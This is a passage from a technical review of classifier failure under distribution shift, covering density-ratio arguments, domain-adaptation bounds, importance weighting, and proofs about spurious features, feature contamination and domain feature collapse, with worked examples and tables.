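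Training also changes the classifier's output outside the source support, but only as a by-product. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a single weight matrix. The paper is about how large pretrained models lose old abilities when they learn new tasks, but the same algebra holds for a change of domain. A gradient step on a training example x changes the matrix's output at another input x′ in proportion to the dot product of x and x′. If x is (1, 0) and x′ is (3, 1), the output changes three times as much at x′ as at x. The step improves the fit at x, but whether it helps or harms at x′ depends on chance or on how the two inputs' labels happen to be related. Ben-Kish and colleagues also point out that no objective on the current data alone can control what happens elsewhere, though other factors can, such as the choice of hypothesis class.

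### Are the errors really on rare inputs?

Whether the output is often wrong on rare inputs is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires target labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a procedure. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The drop might occur because Maryland has more people from groups on which the model was already less accurate in West Virginia. People in the same groups might also have different chances of employment in the two states, or Maryland might have groups that were rare or absent in the training data. The low-density argument covers only the last of these explanations.

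To separate the causes of the change in error, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution, concentrated on inputs that are common in both domains. Its density is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the source and target densities. They move from source to target in three steps and record how the error changes at each one. The first step moves from source inputs to shared inputs, keeping the source labels, and measures the effect of harder but familiar inputs. The second replaces the source labels with target labels and measures the effect of the change in the labelling rule. The third moves from shared inputs to target inputs and measures the effect of inputs that are rare or new.

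In the example with the 0.1% region, the error rises by 29.3 points, from 2.1% to 31.4%. The shared distribution gives the region a probability of 0.24%, so the error on shared inputs is 2.2%. The procedure attributes 29.2 of the 29.3 points to rare inputs and none to a change in the labelling rule. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between hard familiar inputs and rare ones is partly arbitrary, because the shared distribution can be defined in other ways. Their conclusions changed little when they tried some of these alternatives.

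### How small shifts add up

Low-density regions can arise even when each feature shifts only moderately. Suppose an input has 20 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in the source and 1.5 in the target. The best domain classifier that uses one feature assigns values above 0.75 to the target and is right 77% of the time. The best classifier that uses all 20 features relies on their sum. The sum's mean is 30 higher in the target and its standard deviation is √20 ≈ 4.5, so the two means are 6.7 standard deviations apart and the classifier is right 99.96% of the time.

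The log density of a standard normal distribution is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean. Shifting one feature by 1.5 raises the average squared distance by 2.25, which lowers the mean log source density by 1.125 nats (units of the natural logarithm), a factor of about 3. Shifting 20 features by 1.5 each lowers it by 22.5 nats, a factor of about six billion.

The effects accumulate in this way only if the features are independent. Twenty copies of a single feature would distinguish the domains no better than one copy.

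Some domain-variant features hardly lower the density. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, typical of collections whose domains each cover a different part of the variety in the data, from correlation shift, which involves spurious correlations. Its example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The cows and camels are similar. Cows on sand had a density ratio of only 5, yet the classifier that used the ground was wrong on half of the target photographs. The source contained plenty of cows on sand, which this classifier got wrong, so a lack of data there cannot explain the failure.

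### Low density without errors

Even a very low source density need not cause errors. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and suppose the input contains y itself as a feature, plus the 20 shifted features, which have nothing to do with the label. A classifier computes the score

$$2y + 0.1\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{20})$$

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. In the source, the 20 features add noise with a standard deviation of 0.45, which almost never outweighs the 2. In the target they also raise every score by 3 on average. Inputs with the label −1 then score about +1 where they used to score about −2, and the classifier gets 98.7% of them wrong. Inputs with the label +1 stay on the correct side, so the target error is about 49%.

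Other weights give very different results on exactly the same data:

| Weights on the 20 features | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each | 0.0004% | 49% |
| 0.05 on each | Practically 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 on ten, −0.1 on the other ten | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 0 on each | 0 | 0 |

The source density of the target inputs is the same in every row because it depends on the data, not the classifier. So the density alone cannot predict the error.

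Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for the last row. If all the features that either the classifier or the true labelling rule depends on have the same joint distribution in both domains, the target error equals the source error, however much the other features change. The condition has to include the classifier's features because a classifier can depend on features that are irrelevant to the true label, as the swapping rule for cats and dogs depends on an irrelevant pixel.

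The theorem favours classifiers that use few features, which Aaronson and colleagues call sparse. A learner restricted to one feature could not represent the swapping rule, because that rule needs two. The number of examples needed to find the right few features also grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. But real networks are not restricted in this way, and an ordinary first layer mixes all the input features.

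For this reason Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for weighted sums of features, which correspond to directions in the input space. This version explains the third row of the table. With ten positive and ten negative weights, the shifts cancel, so the weighted sum that the classifier uses has the same distribution in both domains. With equal weights, the classifier uses the one direction in which the domains are 6.7 standard deviations apart, so the whole fall of 22.5 nats occurs along that direction.

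The argument should therefore refer to the density in the directions that the classifier or the labelling rule uses. Even then, low density is not sufficient for errors. A classifier with a weight of 0.05 uses the same direction, at the same density, as one with a weight of 0.1, but at 0.05 the shift is usually too small to outweigh the label feature. We would have to study training to explain how large the weights are and why gradient descent would leave any weight on irrelevant features, because the density doesn't explain either.

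If no classifier is perfect, the joint error λ comes back. The target error of the classifier with the fewest mistakes on its source sample is then, with high probability and enough data, at most

$$\frac{\text{opt} + \lambda}{r} + \epsilon$$

Here opt is the lowest source error in the class, and r is again the smallest ratio of source to target probability, now computed only over the features in use. With opt at 1%, λ at 3% and r at 1/2, the upper bound is 8% plus ε. With r at 1/300, it is 12 plus ε, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

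### A bound with a density ratio

Germain and colleagues turned the decomposition of the target error into a bound. In their PAC-Bayesian setting, a learner produces a probability distribution ρ over the classifiers in H, which they call voters. The bound is on the average error of a voter drawn from ρ. When there are two possible labels, this error can be calculated by drawing two voters independently. If they disagree on an input, exactly one is wrong, and if they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The average error is therefore d/2 + e, where d is the probability that the two voters disagree and e is the probability that both are wrong.

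A user can measure the disagreement on target inputs, d_T, without labels. The joint error of two voters requires labels, so the bound takes it from the source, e_S, and corrects it with a density ratio:

$$\varepsilon_T(\rho) \le \tfrac{1}{2}d_T(\rho) + \beta_q\,[e_S(\rho)]^{1-1/q} + \eta, \qquad \beta_q = \left[\mathbb{E}_{S}\left(\frac{T(x,y)}{S(x,y)}\right)^{q}\right]^{1/q}$$

η is the target probability outside the source support, multiplied by the highest error that any voter in H makes there, so it can't be larger than that probability. q sets how strongly the largest density ratios count in β_q. As q goes to infinity, β_q becomes the largest density ratio in the source support.

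The density ratio multiplies the source error, whereas Ben-David and colleagues' bound adds the divergence to it. If the voters in a distribution never err together on the source, the density ratio therefore adds nothing to the bound within the source support. Germain and colleagues note that when the two domains are identical and q is infinite, the bound equals the true error, with no extra λ.

For the classifier with the 0.1% region, all voters are the same, so d_T is 0 and e_S is the source error of 2.1%. The results depend heavily on q:

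| q | β_q | Ceiling on target error |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 300 | 6.29 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 1.38 |
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 0.77 |

The true value is 0.314. With an infinite q, the formula multiplies the whole source error by 300, as if every mistake lay in the region, although 95% of the source error comes from elsewhere. If the source never produced inputs from the region, the bound would be 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.314, which is exact. Having a few source examples in the region therefore makes the bound looser, because the bound counts a region as uncovered only when its source probability is zero. The proof also works if the thin region is counted as uncovered, and the bound is then about 0.315.

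The disagreement term may reveal some errors in low-density regions without labels, because separately trained voters may disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. But voters that all put a weight of 0.1 on the 20 shifted features would make the same mistakes and hardly disagree.

The bound works best where the low-density argument does not apply. The main assumption behind the algorithm in a later paper, *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), is that the target support lies mostly inside the source support. The paper also compares β_q with the weight ratio C, which Ben-David used to measure overlap. If the source covers the target, C computed over individual inputs is the reciprocal of the largest density ratio. Either lowering q in β_q or computing C over larger regions reduces the effect of a few extreme inputs.

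### Nearby data and the transfer exponent

A density ratio compares the domains at a single input, but a learner can also use data close by. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, therefore compare the probabilities of small balls. Let B(x, r) be the set of inputs within a distance r of x, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two inputs. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant C_γ between 0 and 1 satisfies

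$$\Pr\nolimits_{D_S}[B(x,r)] \;\ge\; C_\gamma \left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma} \Pr\nolimits_{D_T}[B(x,r)]$$

for practically every target input x and every r up to Δ. The exponent describes how quickly source data run out, relative to target data, as the neighbourhood around a target input shrinks.

If the density ratio has an upper limit, γ is 0. This is true of the 0.1% region, where C_γ = 1/300. If part of the target lies outside the source support, γ is infinite. Some cases between these extremes cannot be described by density ratios. Suppose the source is uniform over a square with sides of length 1 and the target is uniform over a line across it. The line has no area, so its source probability is zero and the density ratio doesn't exist. But 10,000 source examples would include about three within 0.01 of a typical target input and about 314 within 0.1. Here γ is 1, the difference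 between the dimensions of the square and the line. If the line is the source and the square is the target, most target inputs have no source data near them and γ is infinite. So γ, unlike the divergences, can differ between the two directions of transfer.

Kpotufe and Martinet use γ to describe the best error that any learner can guarantee under covariate shift when the probability of each label changes gradually with the input. When γ is 0, target labels help little unless they far outnumber the source labels. As γ grows, source labels help less, and when γ is infinite they have almost no effect. Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bounds on the error hold even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled target data would not help.

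They give well-separated Gaussians as an example where γ is infinite and which might be hard for any method. The 20 shifted features are such a case, yet the classifier with zero weights on them makes no errors. Both statements are correct, because the guarantee has to cover every gradually changing labelling rule, including rules that depend on the 20 features. The zero-weight classifier succeeds because the true rule does not depend on them.

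### Why estimated ratios fail where data are thin

Users who want to apply the decomposition have to estimate the density ratio from samples, and the estimates are least reliable in exactly the regions that matter. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, describe the usual methods. One trains a domain classifier that estimates the probability π that an input comes from the target. With equally many inputs from each domain, the ratio is

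$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{1 - \pi(x)}$$

A ratio of 300 corresponds to a probability of 0.9967. If the classifier outputs 0.99 instead, the estimated ratio is 99, and if it outputs 0.999, the ratio is 999. An error of less than one percentage point can change the weight by a factor of three in either direction. Estimating the two densities separately avoids this problem but needs very large samples in high dimensions.

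Exact ratios would also leave little useful data. Among 10,000 source examples, about ten from the 0.1% region would carry 30% of the total weight. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights after scaling them to add up to 1. Here it is about 110. The number of examples from the region varies by chance, and having seven or thirteen instead of ten would change the estimated target error to 22% or 40%. With 1,000 source examples, there is a 37% chance that none come from the region, in which case the estimate leaves out the errors there entirely. For the 20 shifted features, an effective sample size of 1 would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ source examples. Kouw and Loog describe the same pattern in failed adaptations, with a few large weights and the rest close to zero. In successful ones, the weights vary smoothly around 1.

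Laghuvarapu and colleagues use kernel mean matching, which skips the densities. It chooses weights that bring certain averages over the source sample close to the same averages over the target sample, and it caps every weight at some limit. They apply it to conformal prediction, where a model outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their theorem limits the gap between the actual and the chosen probability by the remaining mismatch in the averages, an approximation error, and a sampling term:

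$$\Big(5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1}{\text{ESS}}}$$

ESS is the effective sample size. With δ = 0.05, the sampling term is 0.06 when the ESS is 10,000 and 0.59 when it is 110. Capping the weights prevents this growth but leaves a mismatch. With a cap of 20, the ten examples from the region would carry 2% of the total weight, although the region makes up 30% of the target.

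Where the overlap is small, no choice of weights makes both terms small. The extended version of the method therefore drops target inputs with too little source data around them and gives its guarantee only for the rest. In tests on predicting molecular properties, Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that their approach cut the gap by more than half compared with earlier methods. These results concern prediction sets rather than classification error, but the same problem with the weights arises in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a related idea, testable learning with distribution shift, in which a learner must either output a classifier with low target error or reject the target sample.

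### Objections to density as a measure

The density at an input depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a source feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range. If a user records the cube of each value instead, the density becomes 33 at the input that was 0.1 and 0.41 at the input that was 0.9. The data are the same, but one input now seems to lie in a far emptier region than the other. Any version of the argument that depends on the source density alone therefore fails. The density ratio does not change, because a reversible change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. The figure of 22.5 nats also stays the same if one reads it as the average log density ratio over target inputs, which has the same value in that example.

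Representations are a harder case because a network can change the ratio by discarding information. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a single domain compresses the features into a few directions that separate the classes, and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) predicts that features shared by all training images are also suppressed, and studies 11 single-domain collections, including playing cards, leaf diseases and yoga poses. A shifted image can then land in a dense part of the representation, among training images of its own class or a different one, and the density does not show which. So it is unclear which space the argument should refer to. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) therefore starts from a class of feature maps, each of which could plausibly connect the source to the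 target.

Another objection comes from generative models that estimate the density of images. In some tests, flagging images with a low estimated density as unfamiliar did worse than random guessing, which means that the unfamiliar images tended to receive higher densities. This can happen even when the estimates are perfect. Suppose source images consist of 100 independent, normally distributed pixel values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and target images have less contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Target values lie closer to the mean, where the source density is highest, so the mean log source density is 37.5 nats higher for target images than for source images. Yet nearly all target images lie within a distance of 7.5 from the all-zero image, compared with only about 0.01% of source images, because the region near the centre has so little volume.

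This example contradicts the premise that domain-variant features lower the source density. They can still place target inputs in regions that are much less probable under the source than under the target. The average log density ratio here is about 32 nats, so the version that uses the ratio again holds. But the ratio compares two distributions, so nobody can compute it for a single unusual input without knowing what the other target inputs look like.

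A last objection is that a network's failure on an input cannot be explained by the input lying outside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. People often expect networks to be reliable when they interpolate inside the hull and unreliable when they extrapolate beyond it. In high dimensions, however, nearly every test input lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the source, where the network has low error. For example, suppose there are a million training inputs with 100 independent standard normal features. A new input from the same distribution lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre. Along the direction of the new input, the positions of the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of the million is almost certainly below 6. No weighted average of them can reach 10, so the new input is outside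 the hull.

The density ratio of such an input is 1 if the domains are the same, so the version of the argument that uses the ratio is unaffected. A real shift also has a different geometry. Each new source input is extreme in its own direction, and a classifier has no particular reason to depend on that direction. The 20 shifted features, by contrast, move all target inputs 6.7 standard deviations in one common direction, which puts most of them beyond the most extreme of a million source inputs. If the classifier's score depends on that direction, the shift affects every prediction in the same way.

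## Proofs about how training makes networks sensitive to domain-variant features

The 20 shifted features in the previous section caused many errors or none, depending on the weights a classifier gave them, and the source density could not explain those weights. Three groups of researchers have proved theorems about how training affects a classifier's use of domain-variant features. In the data they analyse, other features fully determine the training label, so a classifier could ignore the domain-variant features without making more errors on the source.

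### When the ground predicts the label

An animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel. It is therefore unclear why a learner that can fit its training data perfectly should also use the ground. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study this question on tasks that they call easy to learn. These tasks meet five conditions:

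1. The invariant features, such as shape, fully determine the label.
2. The invariant features have the same distribution in every domain.
3. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones.
4. In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, such as grass and sand.
5. The input lists the two kinds of feature separately, without mixing them.

Each condition rules out a simpler explanation of failure. For example, if shape did not reliably predict the label, the most accurate source classifier would also have to use the ground.

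Most of their analysis concerns the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Let y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) among linear classifiers for which y times the score is at least 1 on every training example. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss approaches this classifier as training continues indefinitely, if a linear classifier can separate the data.

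Suppose shape is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the ground is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The max-margin classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and the ground a weight of 0, even if 99% of the cows stand on grass. A few cows on sand and camels on grass are enough to prevent it from using the ground. So a spurious correlation alone does not make this classifier fail.

### Geometric skew

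Real animals differ in how clearly their shape identifies them. Suppose shape is a score, positive for cows and negative for camels, and 1% of animals have an unclear shape, with a score between −1 and 1. The training set contains 1,000 animals on the usual ground for their species and 10 on the other ground. About ten of the 1,000 will have an unclear shape, and the least clear cow and camel might score 0.2 and −0.2. There is a 90% chance that none of the other 10 animals has an unclear shape. Suppose the least clear cow and camel among those 10 score 1 and −1.

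A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. With a weight of a on shape and b on the ground, the conditions are

$$0.2a + b \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a - b \ge 1$$

for the least clear animals on the usual and the unusual ground. The smallest weights that satisfy both are a = 1.67 and b = 0.67, with a norm of 1.80 instead of 5. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the ground. It labels all 1,010 training animals correctly, but a cow on sand with a shape score of 0.2 gets a total of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a camel.

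Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance geometric skew. Let w_all be the smallest weights on the invariant features that fit all the training data, and w_min the smallest that fit only the minority, the animals on the unusual ground. Their norms are 5 and 1 in the example. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w_sp in the max-margin classifier satisfies, apart from small correction terms,

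$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{min}\|}{\|w_{all}\|}} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{\|w_{all}\|}{\|w_{min}\|} - 1$$

In the animal example, the classifier's weight on the ground feature is therefore between about 0.1 and 4. If the minority shrinks until ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, the lower limit approaches 1. Changing the ground then changes the score by about 2, which is enough to reverse the label of an animal that the classifier fitted with a margin of 1. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole training set, the upper limit is 0 and the classifier ignores the ground.

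The explanation depends on larger training sets needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and photographs but did not prove it. They suspect this happens because larger training sets contain rarer and harder examples.

In the example with a single shape score, relying on the ground can make the classifier wrong on at most 1% of animals. With more features, this kind of reliance can cause far more errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a max-margin classifier to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity, using 20 features such as height, weight and means of transport. The classifier trained on the original data was right for everyone in the test set. They then selected a training set in which the use of public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5%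 of the people in the test set whose use of public transport matched their label, but for only 57.2% of the others.

### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, gradient descent can give weight to the ground. Take the simple task in which every shape score is +1 or −1, and let p be the share of animals on their usual ground. Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case exactly for an exponential loss, starting weights of zero and very small steps. After training time t, the weights on shape and ground are

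$$w_{inv} = \tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_{sp} = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}$$

With p = 0.9, they develop as follows:

| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on ground | Ground weight divided by shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At the start, every animal has the same loss, so the majority dominates the average gradient and raises the weight on the ground. Once the network fits the majority well, the gradients are too small to change this weight much, and it levels off at about 1.10 and never falls. Its influence declines only because the weight on shape keeps growing logarithmically. The ratio of the ground weight to the shape weight would fall to 0.01 at a training time of about 10⁴⁸. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical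 skew because it depends on how often each kind of example occurs.

In this small task, shape always outweighs the ground, so swapping grass and sand causes no errors. At t = 100, an error would require a ground value more than 3.8 times as large as any in training. If some animals have unclear shapes, a smaller change is enough to cause an error.

Duplicating minority examples would balance the gradients and remove the statistical skew. It would not reduce the geometric skew, because a copy of an easy example is no harder to fit than the original.

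### Tests on altered photographs

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for both effects in neural networks by drawing coloured lines across the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own pattern of lines. Half of the training photographs had the pattern of their own class, and the rest had one of the other nine. The accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by at least about 10% when the patterns were no longer correlated with the classes. They attribute this to geometric skew, because the network's weights also had to move further from their starting values to fit more photographs.

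To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs, one with each pattern, so that pattern and class were unrelated across the 50,000 images. They then duplicated the images whose pattern matched their class until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. The duplicates added no new photographs, yet a ResNet trained on the larger set was more vulnerable to changes in the lines. The ResNet trained on the balanced set was not fully robust either, although its training data had neither skew. They suspect that this remaining vulnerability has causes specific to how neural networks learn.

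In another test, they coloured pictures of cats and dogs independently of the label. Of the training pictures, 99.9% were bluish and the rest, about 20, were greenish. When all the test pictures were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

Their explanation is that colour was related to the label in a hidden way. A bluish picture had 95% of its brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green one, so blue minus green was a fainter copy of the picture, which a network could use to recognise the animal. In a greenish picture, blue minus green is a negative of the picture, so the same weights would lead the network to identify the wrong animal. A network could avoid this by using only the sum of the two channels, which is the same for both colours.

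A line that has nothing to do with the label can also cause errors. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one of the three colour channels of every CIFAR-10 photograph. When they made the line brighter at test time, accuracy fell by at least 27%. That channel also contained a faint copy of the photograph, which helped the network identify the class. When they removed the copy and left only the line, brightening the line no longer reduced accuracy. They conclude that the network became sensitive to the line because it had learned to use the faint copy in that channel.

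### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that a network can pick up features that are unrelated to the label and not mixed with useful ones. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who proposed the margin disparity discrepancy.)

In the data model, each input is a sum of many features, and each feature is a direction at right angles to all the others. A core feature has the value +z for a cow and −z for a camel, where z is a random number between 0 and 1. A background feature has the value z for both animals, where z lies between 0 and 1 in the source but between −1 and 0 in the target. All the values of z are independent, and cows and camels are equally common. A classifier that uses only the core features therefore works equally well in both domains.

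The network has one hidden layer of m neurons:

$$h(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\text{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$$

Gradient descent adjusts the hidden weights w_k, while the output weights a_k stay fixed at +1/m or −1/m. Training uses the hinge loss, max(1 − y·h(x), 0), which is zero once the score h(x) has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, does not prevent the effect.

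Consider a neuron with a positive output weight, which raises the score for "cow" whenever it fires, that is, whenever w·x is above zero. Only the examples on which it fires affect its weights, because the ReLU is flat elsewhere. Gradient descent then works as follows:

1. A cow on which the neuron fires adds a little of its input to w. A camel on which it fires subtracts a little of its input.
2. Both changes raise the core weights, because a camel's core values are negative and subtracting them has the same effect as adding a cow's.
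3. For the background weights, the changes have opposite signs, since background values are positive for both animals. The cows raise these weights and the camels lower them.
4. At the start, the neuron fires on about half of each class, so the changes to the background weights cancel.
5. As the core weights grow, the neuron fires more often on cows and less often on camels. The changes no longer cancel, and the background weights grow too.

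If z averages 0.5, the average change per step, apart from a common factor, is:

| | Fires on cows | Fires on camels | Change in a core weight | Change in a background weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron at the start | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| After some training | 75% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Later | 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Linear neuron, at any time | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Neurons with negative output weights come to fire mainly on camels, and their background weights also grow in the positive direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a fixed share of the neurons end up firing on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. In these neurons, the sum of the background weights is about as large as the sum of the core weights, up to logarithmic factors.

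The last row of the table shows why linear networks don't have this problem. Without the ReLU, every example changes the weights of every neuron, so if the two classes are equally common, the changes that cows and camels make to the background weights cancel. These weights then stay about as small as their random starting values. If 60% of the animals were cows, even a linear network of this kind would at first gain some background weight.

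### What happens on the target

Suppose there are 100 core features and 50 background features, and the cow neurons have a weight of 1 on each core feature and 0.8 on each background feature. For a typical cow in the source, the core features contribute 50 and the background features contribute 20, so a cow neuron outputs 70. In the target, the background features contribute −20 and the output falls to 30. The camel neurons output 0 in both cases. If the network's score for this cow was 1 in the source, it is 0.43 in the target, and the hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.57.

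The label is still correct. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that the hinge loss nearly vanishes on the source and stays high on the target. It does not give an error rate, because the hinge loss is positive for any correct score below 1. Errors become likely when the core features are also weak. For a partly hidden cow whose core features average 0.1, the core contributes only 10. In the target, the background outweighs this contribution, so neither kind of neuron fires and the score is 0, which gives no label.

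The size of the effect also depends on how many background features shift together. With one background feature instead of 50, the cow neuron's output would fall only from 50.4 to 49.6. This may be why a brighter line in an otherwise empty channel did not affect the ResNet of Nagarajan and colleagues. That line was also unrelated to the label and separate from the photograph, so one might have expected feature contamination to cause some harm.

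The proof also requires background features to average well above zero in training. The 20 shifted features in the previous section averaged 0 in the source, so their average change in the last column would be zero even in a ReLU network, at least early in training. Feature contamination therefore does not explain why a network would give each of them a weight of 0.1. Practitioners often subtract the average from each pixel before training, so the first layer's inputs also average zero. Later layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the assumption is more plausible there.

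Zhang and colleagues found the same growth of background weights in simulations with other activation functions, other optimisers and a non-linear relationship between core features and label. The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. Neurons in their trained image networks responded to fewer classes than neurons in untrained ones, and this selectivity fell on shifted images. Contamination requires selective neurons, but one would expect them in any network that has learned to separate classes. Zhang and colleagues also added red borders, unrelated to the class, to CIFAR-10 photographs. Visualisations of the features that a ResNet learned from these images differed clearly in colour from those it learned from the originals. This shows that the network represented the irrelevant colour, but it does not show how many errors this caused.

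### Copying a robust network

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a better training target would solve the problem. Their teachers were large pretrained models such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions and performs well under many shifts. For each teacher, they trained a student with the same architecture from random starting weights. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training image instead of predicting labels. They then used source labels to train one linear classifier on the teacher's representation and another on the student's, and tested both on source and target images. The experiments covered six pretrained models and eight data sets.

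They compared the models by effective robustness, the amount by which a model's target accuracy exceeds that of ordinary models with the same source accuracy. For example, suppose ordinary models with 75% source accuracy have 45% target accuracy. A teacher with 75% source accuracy and 65% target accuracy then has an effective robustness of 20 points. A student with the same source accuracy and 55% target accuracy has closed half of the gap between ordinary models and the teacher.

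The results roughly matched this prediction. On the five data sets related to ImageNet, students closed only about half of the average gap between ordinary models and the teachers. They did worse on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, and on DomainNet, which includes photographs and drawings. The students' source accuracy was similar to the teachers', so they had copied the teachers successfully on familiar images.

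Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, because any in the teacher's representation would affect both teacher and student. But a student can learn spurious correlations of its own. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, the student can use the grass to predict the part of the representation that the teacher computes from the cow's shape. The geometric skew argument may explain why the student would do this.

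The teachers had also seen far more varied images than the students. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CLIP stayed robust after images similar to the test images were removed from its training data, so direct familiarity with the test images is not the main reason for its robustness, though the general variety of its training data could still matter. The experiment shows that agreement with a robust model on source images does not guarantee agreement elsewhere, but not how much of the gap is due to feature contamination, spurious correlations or the lack of varied training images.

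### Domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that the best representation for a network trained on a single domain keeps no information about domain features.

The input consists of domain features x_d, such as those that mark an image as an X-ray, and class features x_y, such as the signs of a disease. The two are independent, and in training the class features alone determine the label. The representation z must be sufficient, which means that it keeps all the information in the input about the label. Among sufficient representations, training is assumed to find the one that minimises the information bottleneck loss:

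$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity contains about another. The loss is therefore lower for representations that contain much information about the label and little other information about the input.

The proof compares sufficient representations, which all contain the same amount of information about the label. Their losses therefore differ only in I(x; z), the total information they keep. Information about x_d adds to this total but does not help predict the label. If cows and camels are equally common, the label takes one bit. If photographs of each animal are also equally likely to be bright or dark, a representation of both animal and brightness takes two bits. The loss is 2 − β with brightness and 1 − β without it, so the representation that minimizes the loss leaves out brightness, and I(x_d; z) is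 zero.

The paper links this result to failures in detecting foreign inputs. A classifier of tissue images that has discarded everything except disease features cannot detect that an input is a handwritten digit. The experiments measured a detector's error rate on one kind of input, familiar or foreign, when it is set to identify 95% of the other kind correctly. A detector with no information would have an error rate of about 95%.

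A detector that used the confidence of a ResNet fine-tuned on images of colon tissue had an average rate of 53.0% over eight foreign data sets. (The abstract gives this figure for handwritten digits, but the table shows 38.2% for them.) A detector that compared the same inputs in the representation of DINOv2, a broadly pretrained model that was not fine-tuned, had a rate of nearly 0%.

These results do not show that the fine-tuned network had lost all domain information, because a poor detector may fail to use information that the representation contains. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure mutual information directly. A detector that works well, however, proves that the information is there. On the same fine-tuned network for colon tissue, a detector based on distances between features reduced the rate from 53.0% to 12.5%, and on kidney tissue from 76.6% to 3.8%. Much of the domain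 information had therefore survived, perhaps from the network's earlier training on ImageNet. But a ResNet trained from scratch also had an average rate of 32.9% with its better detector, far below 95%. Yang, Kar and colleagues' later paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, describes the suppression of certain directions in the representation, which is easier to reconcile with this partial loss.

### Whether the two results conflict

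Feature contamination means that a network keeps background features it does not need. Domain feature collapse means that it discards them. The data models are similar, but the theorems describe different learners:

| | Feature contamination | Domain feature collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant features | Independent of the label and the core features | Independent of the class features, which determine the label |
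| Learner | A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent on the hinge loss | Any representation that minimises the bottleneck loss exactly |
| Result | The hidden neurons respond to background features | The representation has no information about domain features |
| Failure | High loss when the background changes | Foreign inputs go unnoticed |

The theorems are consistent because the network that Zhang and colleagues analyse does not minimise the bottleneck loss. Its training loss has no term for the information in the hidden layer, so training need not produce the most compact representation. Weight decay penalises large weights, but small weights can still pass on information. The contaminated network is sufficient, or nearly so, but not minimal.

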